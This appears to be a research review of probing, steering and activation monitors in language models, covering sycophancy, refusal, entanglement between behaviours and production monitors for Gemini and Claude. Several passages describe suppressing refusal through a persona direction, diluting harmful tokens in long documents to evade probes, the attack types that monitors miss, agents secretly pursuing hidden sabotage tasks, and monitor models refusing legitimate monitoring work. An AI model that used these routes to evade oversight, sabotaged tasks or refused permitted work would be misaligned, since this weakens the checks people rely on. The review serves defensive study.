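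A single monitor can also cover both kinds, even when their directions differ. In Llama, a probe trained on a mixture of the two scored 0.92 on each, matching the specialized probes.

The mechanism of sycophancy also depends on the form of the pressure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When the user names a wrong answer, a small set of early heads carries that opinion forward before the model retrieves its own answer. A different set of heads suppresses the model's original answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?"

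### Three motives for agreeing

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive into warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. They use these terms as labels for patterns in the model and don't claim that it feels warmth or fear.

The researchers wrote a system prompt for each motive, describing a person with that motive. A fourth prompt, the baseline, described someone balanced and honest. They also had a language model generate 948 situations in which someone is under pressure to agree, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading figures. They ran Gemma-2-9B on every situation under all four prompts and recorded its activation at the last prompt token, before it replied.

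These activations depend mostly on the situation, and those of two different personas in the same situation have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. To isolate the effect of the persona, the researchers subtracted the activation for the same situation under the baseline prompt. A clustering algorithm then sorted the examples perfectly by prompt without seeing the labels. Linear probes were also 100% accurate on held-out situations, starting at layer 14, the earliest layer they examined.

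The replies were harder to tell apart. A language model read only the reply and chose which prompt had produced it, from the four prompts and a fifth that discouraged sycophancy. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognized approval-seeking in 72.0% of cases, warmth in 48.6% and conflict avoidance in 18.7%.

Jain and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the activations contain distinctions that aren't visible in the text. But the comparison favors the probe, which was trained on about 3,000 labeled examples and used activations computed from the system prompt itself. The language model had no such training and wasn't given the prompt. A text classifier given the system prompt would also score perfectly.

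### How the design makes the motives easy to separate

Subtracting a matched baseline removes most of what would make the motives hard to distinguish. Suppose the activation for situation i under prompt k is

sᵢ + pₖ + eᵢₖ

where s comes from the situation, p from the system prompt and e from everything else. Subtracting the activation under the baseline prompt (k = 0) leaves

(pₖ − p₀) + (eᵢₖ − eᵢ₀)

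The subtraction removes the situation, so if e is small, all the examples for one prompt gather around a single point. Three system prompts about different kinds of weather would probably produce perfect clusters too. Subtraction is a reasonable way to study what a prompt adds, but a monitor used on ordinary conversations has no matched baseline to subtract.

A deeper problem is that the researchers assigned the motives by prompt, so the labels record which prompt they used, not why the model agreed or even whether it did.

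Jain and colleagues addressed part of this objection with 80 new scenarios without persona prompts, 20 for each of the three motives and 20 neutral. New probes identified the motive with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% from layer 22. However, each motive had its own kind of situation: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance for warmth, a chance of recognition or promotion for approval-seeking, and a hostile person for conflict avoidance. A probe could therefore score well by recognizing features of the situation, such as hostility, rather than the motive. They acknowledge that regularities in the scenarios' text may explain the separation.

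They also tested whether probes trained with persona prompts worked on the new scenarios. The probes scored only 33% to 45%, where chance is 33%. Persona prompts shift all activations by a common offset, which puts a probe's boundaries in the wrong place for prompts without a persona. The researchers removed the offset by rescaling each set of activations by its own average and spread. Accuracy then reached 81.7% at layer 22 and 45% to 65% at the other five layers.

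This is better evidence that the persona prompts and the situations have something in common. They may share only a topic, since the conflict-avoidant prompt mentions backlash and confrontation and the matching scenarios describe them. The figure also corresponds to only 49 of 60 scenarios at the best of six layers. A monitor can't compute the correction from a single conversation, because the correction requires the average of a set of new examples.

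The probes separated the motives perfectly, but the motives' average shifts pointed in similar directions. At layer 18, the shifts for warmth and conflict avoidance had a cosine of 0.87, so about 76% of the squared length of each lay along the other. Even the least similar pair, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance, had a cosine of 0.63.

### Adding and removing the motives

Jain and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect behavior. At layer 18, they added each motive's average shift, restricted to its eight leading components, to runs with the baseline prompt. On average, this reproduced 98% of the behavioral change for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Only the approval-seeking result is dependable. Its standard deviation was 34 percentage points, compared with 230 for warmth, so the average for warmth is a poor guide to any one situation.

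For the opposite test, they projected up to 32 directions out of runs that used a motive's own prompt. They measured D, the resulting change in the model's probabilities for the next token, and calculated

necessity = (D_motive − D_random) / (D_layer − D_random)

The three values of D come from removing the motive's directions, removing the same number of random directions, and setting the layer's whole output to zero. A score of 1 would mean the motive's directions account for the layer's entire effect, but no motive scored above 0.07.

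The researchers conclude that the model encodes the motives redundantly, so removing one copy has little effect. That may be right, but the test is too narrow to establish it. They removed the directions at a single layer and only at the last token, so later layers could recover the persona from the system prompt. Setting a whole layer to zero is also so disruptive that the score might stay low even if the motive disappeared completely. And a change in the next token's probabilities doesn't show whether the full reply would still be sycophantic.

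### A capitulation direction that failed validation

The results are much less clear-cut when the labels record what the model did. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged their answers in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt or claiming expertise. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama did so 43.1% of the time.

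The researchers looked for a direction that would predict these switches from the activation just before the second answer. They used the difference of averages between switching and holding firm, and checked it with a five-part protocol:

- They computed the difference separately within each question that had produced both outcomes, then averaged, so that a difficult topic couldn't pass for capitulation.
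- They tested the direction on questions that they had left out entirely, because conversations about the same question share most of their text.
- They repeated the procedure 20 times with the outcomes shuffled within each question, to see what scores meaningless labels would produce.
- As a positive control, they used the same procedure to distinguish prompts that contained a challenge from prompts that didn't.
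- They decided in advance that a usable direction must have an AUROC of at least 0.70 and score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the questions used to find the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On held-out questions, at the best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Needed to beat shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

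Neither direction passed. In an earlier pilot with 52 conversations and 1,536 dimensions, the direction scored 0.814 on the data used to find it but 0.53 on held-out questions. We would expect this overfitting from Cover's theorem. A researcher who looked only at the first score could easily have reported success.

These models may still have an internal signal of capitulation despite this failure. They always chose the most probable next token, so the conversation up to that point already determined whether they would switch. The information may lie at other tokens, or in a form that a difference of averages can't capture. The positive control was also very easy to pass, since adding a challenge makes the prompt longer. Larger models may represent capitulation more clearly.

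Other probes may do so much better because they detect that a model has already given in, which is easier than predicting that it will. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.6% accuracy from the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B. But the paper's example gives the same conversation two different endings, which a probe can distinguish only by reading the model's second answer. The probes of Baez and colleagues also read the activations after the reply.

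### When a mode is readable but its subspace isn't needed

Genadi and colleagues found an accurate probe, but steering along its direction barely changed how often the model switched from correct to incorrect answers. The rate was 41.2% with steering and 40.7% without. Steering a few attention heads reduced it to 34.4%.

A direction that steers well may still account for little of what the model normally does. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered Qwen2.5-7B along a sycophancy direction and cut its average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. They then ran the model with sycophantic instructions and replaced only the activation's component along that direction with its value from a run with non-sycophantic instructions. This accounted for less than a third of the difference in behavior between the two runs. For refusal, restoring a single direction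 recovered 94% of the signal lost when they disabled the components that produce it. The tests differ, but they suggest that one direction captures much more of refusal than of sycophancy.

Directions for critical characters, such as a skeptic, can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that they reduced it 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, despite having low cosine similarity with that direction.

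If a probe can detect a mode in a subspace that the behavior doesn't depend on, then "separable" describes what the activations contain, not how the model produces the behavior. The probe may be detecting a by-product or one of several copies of the signal. That can be enough for a monitor if the signal reliably accompanies the behavior.

This becomes a problem when a developer uses the same subspace to fix the model. At layer 18 of Gemma-2, removing ten directions left a new probe no better than chance at telling the three motives apart. Removing 32 directions there scored below 0.003 for necessity. A developer who removed these directions and then checked the probe could conclude that the motives were gone, even if the model's replies were still as flattering.

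## If two modes have separate directions, are the behaviors independent?

A probe can detect sycophancy in a subspace that sycophantic answers barely depend on. A behavior can also depend heavily on a direction that looks unrelated to it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the usual rule that one can change two features independently only if their directions are at right angles. Under this rule, right angles are necessary for independence but don't guarantee it.

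### A persona that suppresses refusal

In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for a compliant persona has a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so about 3% of its squared length lies along it. Yet *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that steering along the persona direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Projecting out the persona direction brought the rate back to 96.8%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosine was −0.28, steering cut the rate from 69.0% to 31.9%.

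Steering sometimes replaced refusals with degraded text rather than harmful help. In Llama, 56% of the steered responses were incoherent or otherwise degraded, and 42% complied with the request. The projection that restored refusals to 96.8% took place at the layer where steering had just added the direction, so it only undid the steering. Projecting two layers later is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9%.

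A vector with a small cosine to the refusal direction can also cancel refusal directly if it is long enough. At a cosine of −0.18, the vector pushes activations backward along the refusal direction by 18% of its own length, so it closes the gap between harmful and harmless requests completely if it is 5.6 times as long as that gap. But adding the refusal direction back in later layers restored refusal to 65.5% at most, which suggests that cancellation isn't the whole explanation. The paper proposes that the model still computes a refusal signal but the persona stops it from reaching the response.

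### How later layers connect separate directions

As with the two refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, later layers can connect directions that are at right angles. Let v be the steering direction and r the weights of a probe that reads a second behavior a few layers later. If the layers in between act roughly like a matrix W, steering changes the reading of the second behavior by

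r · (Wv)

The cosine between the two directions reflects only r · v, not the effect of the intermediate layers, W. Suppose v is (1, 0), r is (0, 1), and W subtracts twice the first coordinate from the second. Then r · v is 0, but Wv is (1, −2), so r · (Wv) is −2. Steering along v therefore suppresses the second behavior even though the two directions are at right angles.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how often steering one behavior changes another. They steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviors, such as thoroughness and initiative, and had another model score the responses on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a statistically significant side effect. The typical significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

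The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variance in these side effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. Part of the problem is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't, so a single number for a pair of behaviors can't predict both effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this.

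Ong and colleagues then estimated W from ordinary text, without any steering, and used the formula above to predict side effects. Among the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the formula got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The formula was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behavior changed under any steering.

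Many of these side effects have little to do with safety. One pattern, how much the model elaborates, accounted for about 64% of the variance. For refusal, the evidence conflicts. Ong and colleagues found that steering vectors with a higher cosine with the refusal direction did not increase refusal more. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, across six models, this cosine does predict how steering changes jailbreak success. The second test is probably better, because Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline harmful requests. Even so, a cosine near zero is weak evidence that a steering vector is safe.

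### When behaviors feed into the same decision

Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared categories of refusal with one another, such as requests involving copyright, sexual content or deception, and did the same for topics within sycophancy. Their results therefore concern interference within each mode, not between refusal and sycophancy.

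They suspected that the categories would look alike mainly because all of them involve the same final choice. To measure this choice for refusal, they told the model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY and computed the margin

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

They pooled the activation differences from every category, ran PCA, and found the two components that correlated most strongly with μ. They call the space spanned by these two components the decision subspace. They projected this subspace out, found a new plane for each category in what was left, and measured how much the planes overlapped.

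In a separate experiment, they projected one category's plane out of the activations while the model ran and measured how far μ moved for that category and for the others. The table gives averages over the last 12 layers of three models.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between categories, decision part included | 0.833 | 0.246 | 0.301 |
| Overlap with the decision part removed | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
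| Change in μ for the category projected out | 4.06 | 5.03 | 3.11 |
| Average change in μ for the other categories | 3.71 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Correlation between overlap and effect on another category | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The overlaps are far above the chance value of about 0.0005, so the categories share more than the decision. Sharma and colleagues say that the decision part inflates the original overlap, but these averages support this only for Llama. In the other two models, removing the decision part slightly raised the overlap.

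Projecting out one category's plane moved the margin for other categories nearly as much as for its own. On a second dataset, removing Gemma's plane for sexual content lowered the margin by 4.23 for requests of that kind and by 3.74 to 4.01 for the seven other categories. This could reflect a shared decision to refuse rather than severe entanglement between the categories, because the planes still contained the decision part. If all the categories feed into one decision, removing any of these planes will disturb it. We can't tell from this experiment whether the category-specific remainder could be changed on its own.

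Some effects were mostly one-way. In Gemma, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected the harmful and sexual content categories, while removing either of those planes had little effect on the deceptive requests category. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to decision coupling, or how closely a category's plane aligns with the decision subspace.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate determines whether the model refuses, and the directions for categories A and B are a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0, 1). Their overlap is 0.36 whichever one we start from. Projecting a out of b leaves (−0.48, 0.64), so removing A lowers B's first coordinate from 0 to −0.48 and changes the decision about B. Projecting b out of a leaves (0.8, 0), so removing B doesn't change the decision about A.

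In the experiments, removing a plane had large effects on other categories mainly when the overlap was high and the plane was also close to the decision subspace. Support for this account is uneven. The pattern was weak in Mistral, and in another analysis in the same paper, larger angles were associated with stronger effects in several models, contrary to the main result.

Overlap alone was a poor predictor. It explained 18% of the variance in Llama, 5% in Mistral and 3% in Gemma (the squares of the correlations in the table). The correlations also depend on how the researchers define the decision. When they removed four components instead of two, all three fell to between −0.04 and 0.10.

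### Behaviors linked by training documents

Two behaviors can also become linked because they appear together in a model's training text. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links deliberately, using three invented characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, Quanquer studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

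The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about a character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text. After this training, the first trait usually did not appear, and the second never did. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers that showed only the first trait. The second trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. For instance, a model fine-tuned to take an interest in quantum mechanics began to say it wanted to subjugate humanity. Models that had not been trained on the documents showed no such change after the same fine-tuning.

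The link was fairly specific. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on a similar but different trait, such as an interest in chemistry, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. But Qwen may have learned some of this specificity directly from the documents, because the instructions for writing about Acaciawl included the rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. Ordinary training text rarely states such rules, so links that form naturally may be weaker or less selective.

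Links between traits can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character that shared Ducky's dislike of human friendships and also recommended whisky. Fine-tuning Qwen only on the rubber-duck style then made it recommend whisky in 64% of answers. The corresponding figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. No document mentioned the two linked traits together, so a developer searching the training data for such documents would find none.

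Steering with the first trait's direction also brought out the second trait in up to 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. To test whether overlap between the two directions explained this, the researchers projected the second trait's direction out of the steering vector, making the two orthogonal. The second trait still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers, respectively.

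These are the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths, and each appears to rest on only ten answers, so the small differences mean little. But the links clearly survived after the overlap was removed. A likely explanation is that the first trait moves the model toward a character it has read about, and later layers supply the character's other trait. The persona selection model, which offers a similar account of emergent misalignment, would predict this. Hahm and colleagues did not trace the mechanism, so the explanation is untested.

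### Safety and general ability

Developers want a model to keep its safety training when customers fine-tune it. One proposal is to find a safety subspace in the model's weights and block or filter changes to it. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and took the leading directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They repeated the tests with models they had trained only on safe responses. The subspace's leading directions strengthened whatever the new training taught, whether mathematics or harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should have relied on it more than training on mathematics did.

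In one test, researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, then kept only part of the resulting change in weights. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on math problems from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the change along half of the candidate directions gave 55% accuracy and a harmfulness of 1.80. Keeping it along the same number of random directions gave 52% and 1.68. The candidate directions retained more of both the math skill and the harmfulness, so a filter based on them could not separate the two.

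Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations. The leading directions for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for math prompts. This result shows that harmful prompts do not occupy a subspace of their own, but it does not establish the paper's conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. A probe may still distinguish harmful prompts from others, even if their subspaces largely overlap.

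The weight experiments also concern skills a model is learning, which may be harder to separate from safety than skills it already has. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured how editing activations affects existing abilities. They applied five steering methods to three models to remove refusal, reduce invented or unsupported statements, or reduce bias. They then tested the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas of behavior.

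Their measure of entanglement is

entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the average covers the datasets that the steering did not target. Because the formula squares each change, improvements count as entanglement too. Reasoning hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviors, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgments changed the most. Their entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models.

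Some individual changes were much larger. Scores on social behaviors fell by as much as 76%, and removing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against invented statements moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. The changes depended on the model and the method, so results from one combination may not predict those from another.

These results help explain why removing the refusal direction seemed to have so few side effects in the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, who tested mainly knowledge, science and mathematics. Siu and colleagues also found reasoning nearly intact after removing refusal, but the models became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations. A developer who checks only standard benchmarks would miss most of the side effects.

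### Removing the side effects

An obvious remedy is to put the steering directions at right angles before using them. The results are mixed.

- *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that this reduced interference between traits but did not eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy were especially hard to separate, because the data contained almost no examples that were warm without being sycophantic.
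- *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making all personality directions strictly orthogonal substantially weakened steering. Its method therefore adjusts only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.
- *PERSONA* (2026) reports that personality vectors were causally independent when researchers changed several traits together, although some of the vectors were still correlated, such as those for being nervous and careless.

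The last result is compatible with the others. At least half of the pairs Ong and colleagues tested had no detectable side effect, so some sets of traits may well be independent.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, propose a more targeted remedy for one side effect of steering, the loss of resistance to jailbreaks. They steered three models toward or away from power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), then searched for a direction to project out of each steering vector.

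The search chooses this direction so that the model refuses harmful requests at least as often as it did before steering, gives responses close to those the original vector produced, and avoids new refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
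| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction projected out of the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction projected out of the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of the intended change in behavior, depending on the model. They also worked against three kinds of attack that the researchers did not use in the search. Wrongful refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by at most 3.2 percentage points over the unsteered model. The third row again shows that overlap with the refusal direction accounts for only part of the problem.

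Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a steering vector that harms safety is separable from the part that produces the intended behavior. The practical result is strong, but the correction may do more than remove a harmful part. In both Qwen models, jailbreaks succeeded less often than without steering, whereas removing only the harmful part should have left the success rate about the same. Projection can give a vector components it didn't have before. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the second coordinate promotes refusal. Projecting out the direction (0.71, −0.71) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which pushes toward refusal although the original vector did not. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from steering the model toward refusal, within the limits that the search sets.

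In a test on Llama with the corrigibility vector, dropping the limit on wrongful refusals raised wrongful refusals by 13.2 points over the unsteered model, and dropping both limits raised them by 50.4 points. The method protects only the behaviors in its objective, so a corrected vector could still make a model more sycophantic unless the developer included sycophancy in the search.

### Reading and writing entangled modes

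A monitor only reads activations, so it can't cause side effects in the model. Entanglement can still make it inaccurate, because a harmless mode may raise the score for a harmful one. Training the monitor can often correct for this. The two modes in the earlier example shift activations by A = (1, 0.2, 0) and B = (1, −0.2, 0), with a cosine of 0.92, but a probe with weights (0.2, 1, 0) gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.

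Making the probe insensitive to B weakens its signal, because it can then use only the part of A at right angles to B. That part is about 38% of A's length, while the random variation in the activations stays the same. The developer also needs training examples in which the two modes occur separately, and the data on warmth and sycophancy show that these can be hard to find.

The persona experiments suggest a different risk for monitors. If a compliant persona blocks refusal only in the late layers, the refusal signal in earlier layers may stay high while the model complies. A monitor that read only the earlier layers would then wrongly report a refusal. To avoid this error, it would also need to detect the persona or check the response itself.

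An intervention is harder to confine to one behavior because it changes the input to every later layer. To avoid affecting other behaviors, a steering vector v must make r · (Wv) zero for each of them, where r now represents how the model itself uses the activation to produce that behavior. A vector with thousands of dimensions can satisfy many such conditions. But the developer has to know which behaviors to protect and how later layers will transform the vector, and each condition may remove some of the intended effect.

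A developer can reduce these side effects by steering less often. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which steers only when the prompt's activations are close enough to a target pattern. For refusal, this was about as effective as the strongest unconditional steering, with much less entanglement. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary requests, so the condition triggered when it shouldn't have.

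## How well do monitors that read activations work while a model runs?

Conditional steering uses a simple monitor to determine when to steer. Developers can also use a monitor alone to choose which conversations to block or check more closely. The strongest monitors so far are language models that read what another model writes, including its reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

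Activations may contain information that is missing from the text, but monitoring real traffic is harder than testing a probe on a dataset. Conversations can be very long, nearly all are harmless, and many harmless ones are about the same subjects as harmful ones. A monitor that has learned to detect a subject instead of a behavioral mode will raise false alarms on harmless conversations about that subject.

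### From activations to an alarm

A typical monitor works in five steps.

1. It copies the activations at chosen layers and tokens. The model computes these anyway, so copying them costs little.
2. A probe gives each token a score.
3. The monitor pools the token scores into one score for the prompt or response.
4. It compares that score with a threshold, which the developer has set on harmless traffic to get the desired false-positive rate.
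5. It passes flagged cases to a slower and more accurate check, usually another language model.

How a monitor pools its token scores can determine whether it works. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and harmless ones score −1. In a 100-token message with 20 harmful tokens, the average is 0.2. If an attacker puts the same 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document, the average falls to −0.99. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a long document is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by chance.

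In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of pooling across tokens. They trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long prompts that were mostly computer code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks in the long prompts. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack but flagged 82.1% of the harmless prompts. Their preferred design, which computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average, missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

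Response length also causes problems during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model whose responses grew longer during training until they easily evaded probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last token.

A monitor that can interrupt a response must score it before it is complete, which complicates the probe's training. The label usually covers a whole exchange, and two exchanges can begin with the same harmless text before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate on the shared opening. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this by weighting the error at each token t by

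wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and the sum covers all the scored tokens. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the largest penalties fall on the highest scores, which are the ones that would set off a false alarm.

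### When bad cases are rare

Suppose 100 of a million responses are bad, and a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose also that a second check reviews the responses the probe flags and leaves the flag on 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Bad | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 81 | about 100 |

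Fewer than 1% of the probe's flags are correct, compared with 45% of those the second check also flags. This second, more compute-intensive check runs on only about 1% of the traffic. Without it, the probe would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% to reduce false alarms to 100.

The calculation assumes the second check is no more likely than usual to be wrong about cases the probe misclassified. If both flag chemistry homework as weapons research, and the second check keeps 10% of the probe's false alarms, about 1,000 remain. The second check also can't recover the 10 bad cases the probe missed. A developer may therefore prefer to set the probe's threshold low and run more second checks.

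### Probes for Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares a simple linear probe, the preferred design with 10-token windows, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts.

| | Linear probe, averaged | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
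| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe detects short attacks as well as the language model does and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. It does much worse on attacks that build up over several turns and on those disguised as stories. Its training set included conversations that turned malicious over several turns, so training on the right kind of data doesn't always close such gaps.

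The subject of a prompt clearly affects the probe's score, since the probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. But it must detect more than the subject, because it also flagged 91% of the short attack requests, which concern security too. It helped that the training data included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. The remaining false alarms are partly due to the threshold, which the researchers chose by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question.

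They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies inputs with clearly high or low scores, and Flash classifies the uncertain ones, about 8%. The combination had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, although the error bars are wide. Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

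Anthropic's system is meant to stop jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system alongside real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The system needed about a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange.

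Recall has to be estimated from deliberate attacks, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained. Over roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is impressive protection, but one success is too few to show that the probe made the system safer than the earlier two-stage system, which had no probe. Testers of that system found five such attacks in 569,000 attempts, a rate equivalent to about 1.7 in 198,000.

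A test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges gives better evidence that the probe helps. The probe and the small classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two text classifiers did together. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and the classifier were less likely to make the same errors. The probe did flag more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers, which suggests that it relies more on the topic. These extra flags are tolerable because most of them lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

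### Watching agents for sabotage

Both production systems look for dangerous requests and answers, which a careful reader could usually recognize from the text. It is harder to catch an agent that works on a hidden task while appearing to do what the user asked. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch such agents by looking for statements that the model believes are false.

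They first built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half with a falsehood and half without. Nearly every transcript contains enough information to tell whether the last reply is false. About three-quarters come from existing datasets to which the researchers added a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. That reply can be false after an honest answer, or a true confession after a lie, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a deceptive tone earlier in the conversation.

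They trained four kinds of probe, each on six layers:

- a set of linear probes, one per layer, whose scores are averaged
- a set of small neural networks, combined in the same way
- a covariance probe, which also uses how different parts of the activations vary together across tokens
- a small transformer that combines information across both tokens and layers.

The first two read a single token, while the others read the whole of the last user message and reply.

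To check an agent, the monitor adds a question after each of its steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It then fills in the answer itself, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and computes

score = probe("No") − probe("Yes")

The score should be high if the agent has worked on a hidden task and low otherwise, because "No" is false and "Yes" is true only when it has. Anything in the conversation that raises both probe readings equally cancels out.

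The researchers compared probes, which read the agent's activations, with monitors that read its actions as text. They used two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where agents use software tools to complete ordinary tasks. In some runs, the instructions also gave the agent a hidden task. With the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 as the agent, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors.

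These seemingly small differences matter at a low false-positive rate. On BashArena, at a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance probe flagged 73% of the steps the agent took after beginning the hidden task. The text monitor with the closest AUROC, built on Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged 35%.

The comparison favors the probes in some ways. None of the text monitors had access to the agent's reasoning. Some commercial models refused to assess many steps because their providers' filters misclassified the monitoring as an attack. Most importantly, the text monitors didn't have access to the hidden instructions, which were in the model's context when it computed the activations that the probes read.

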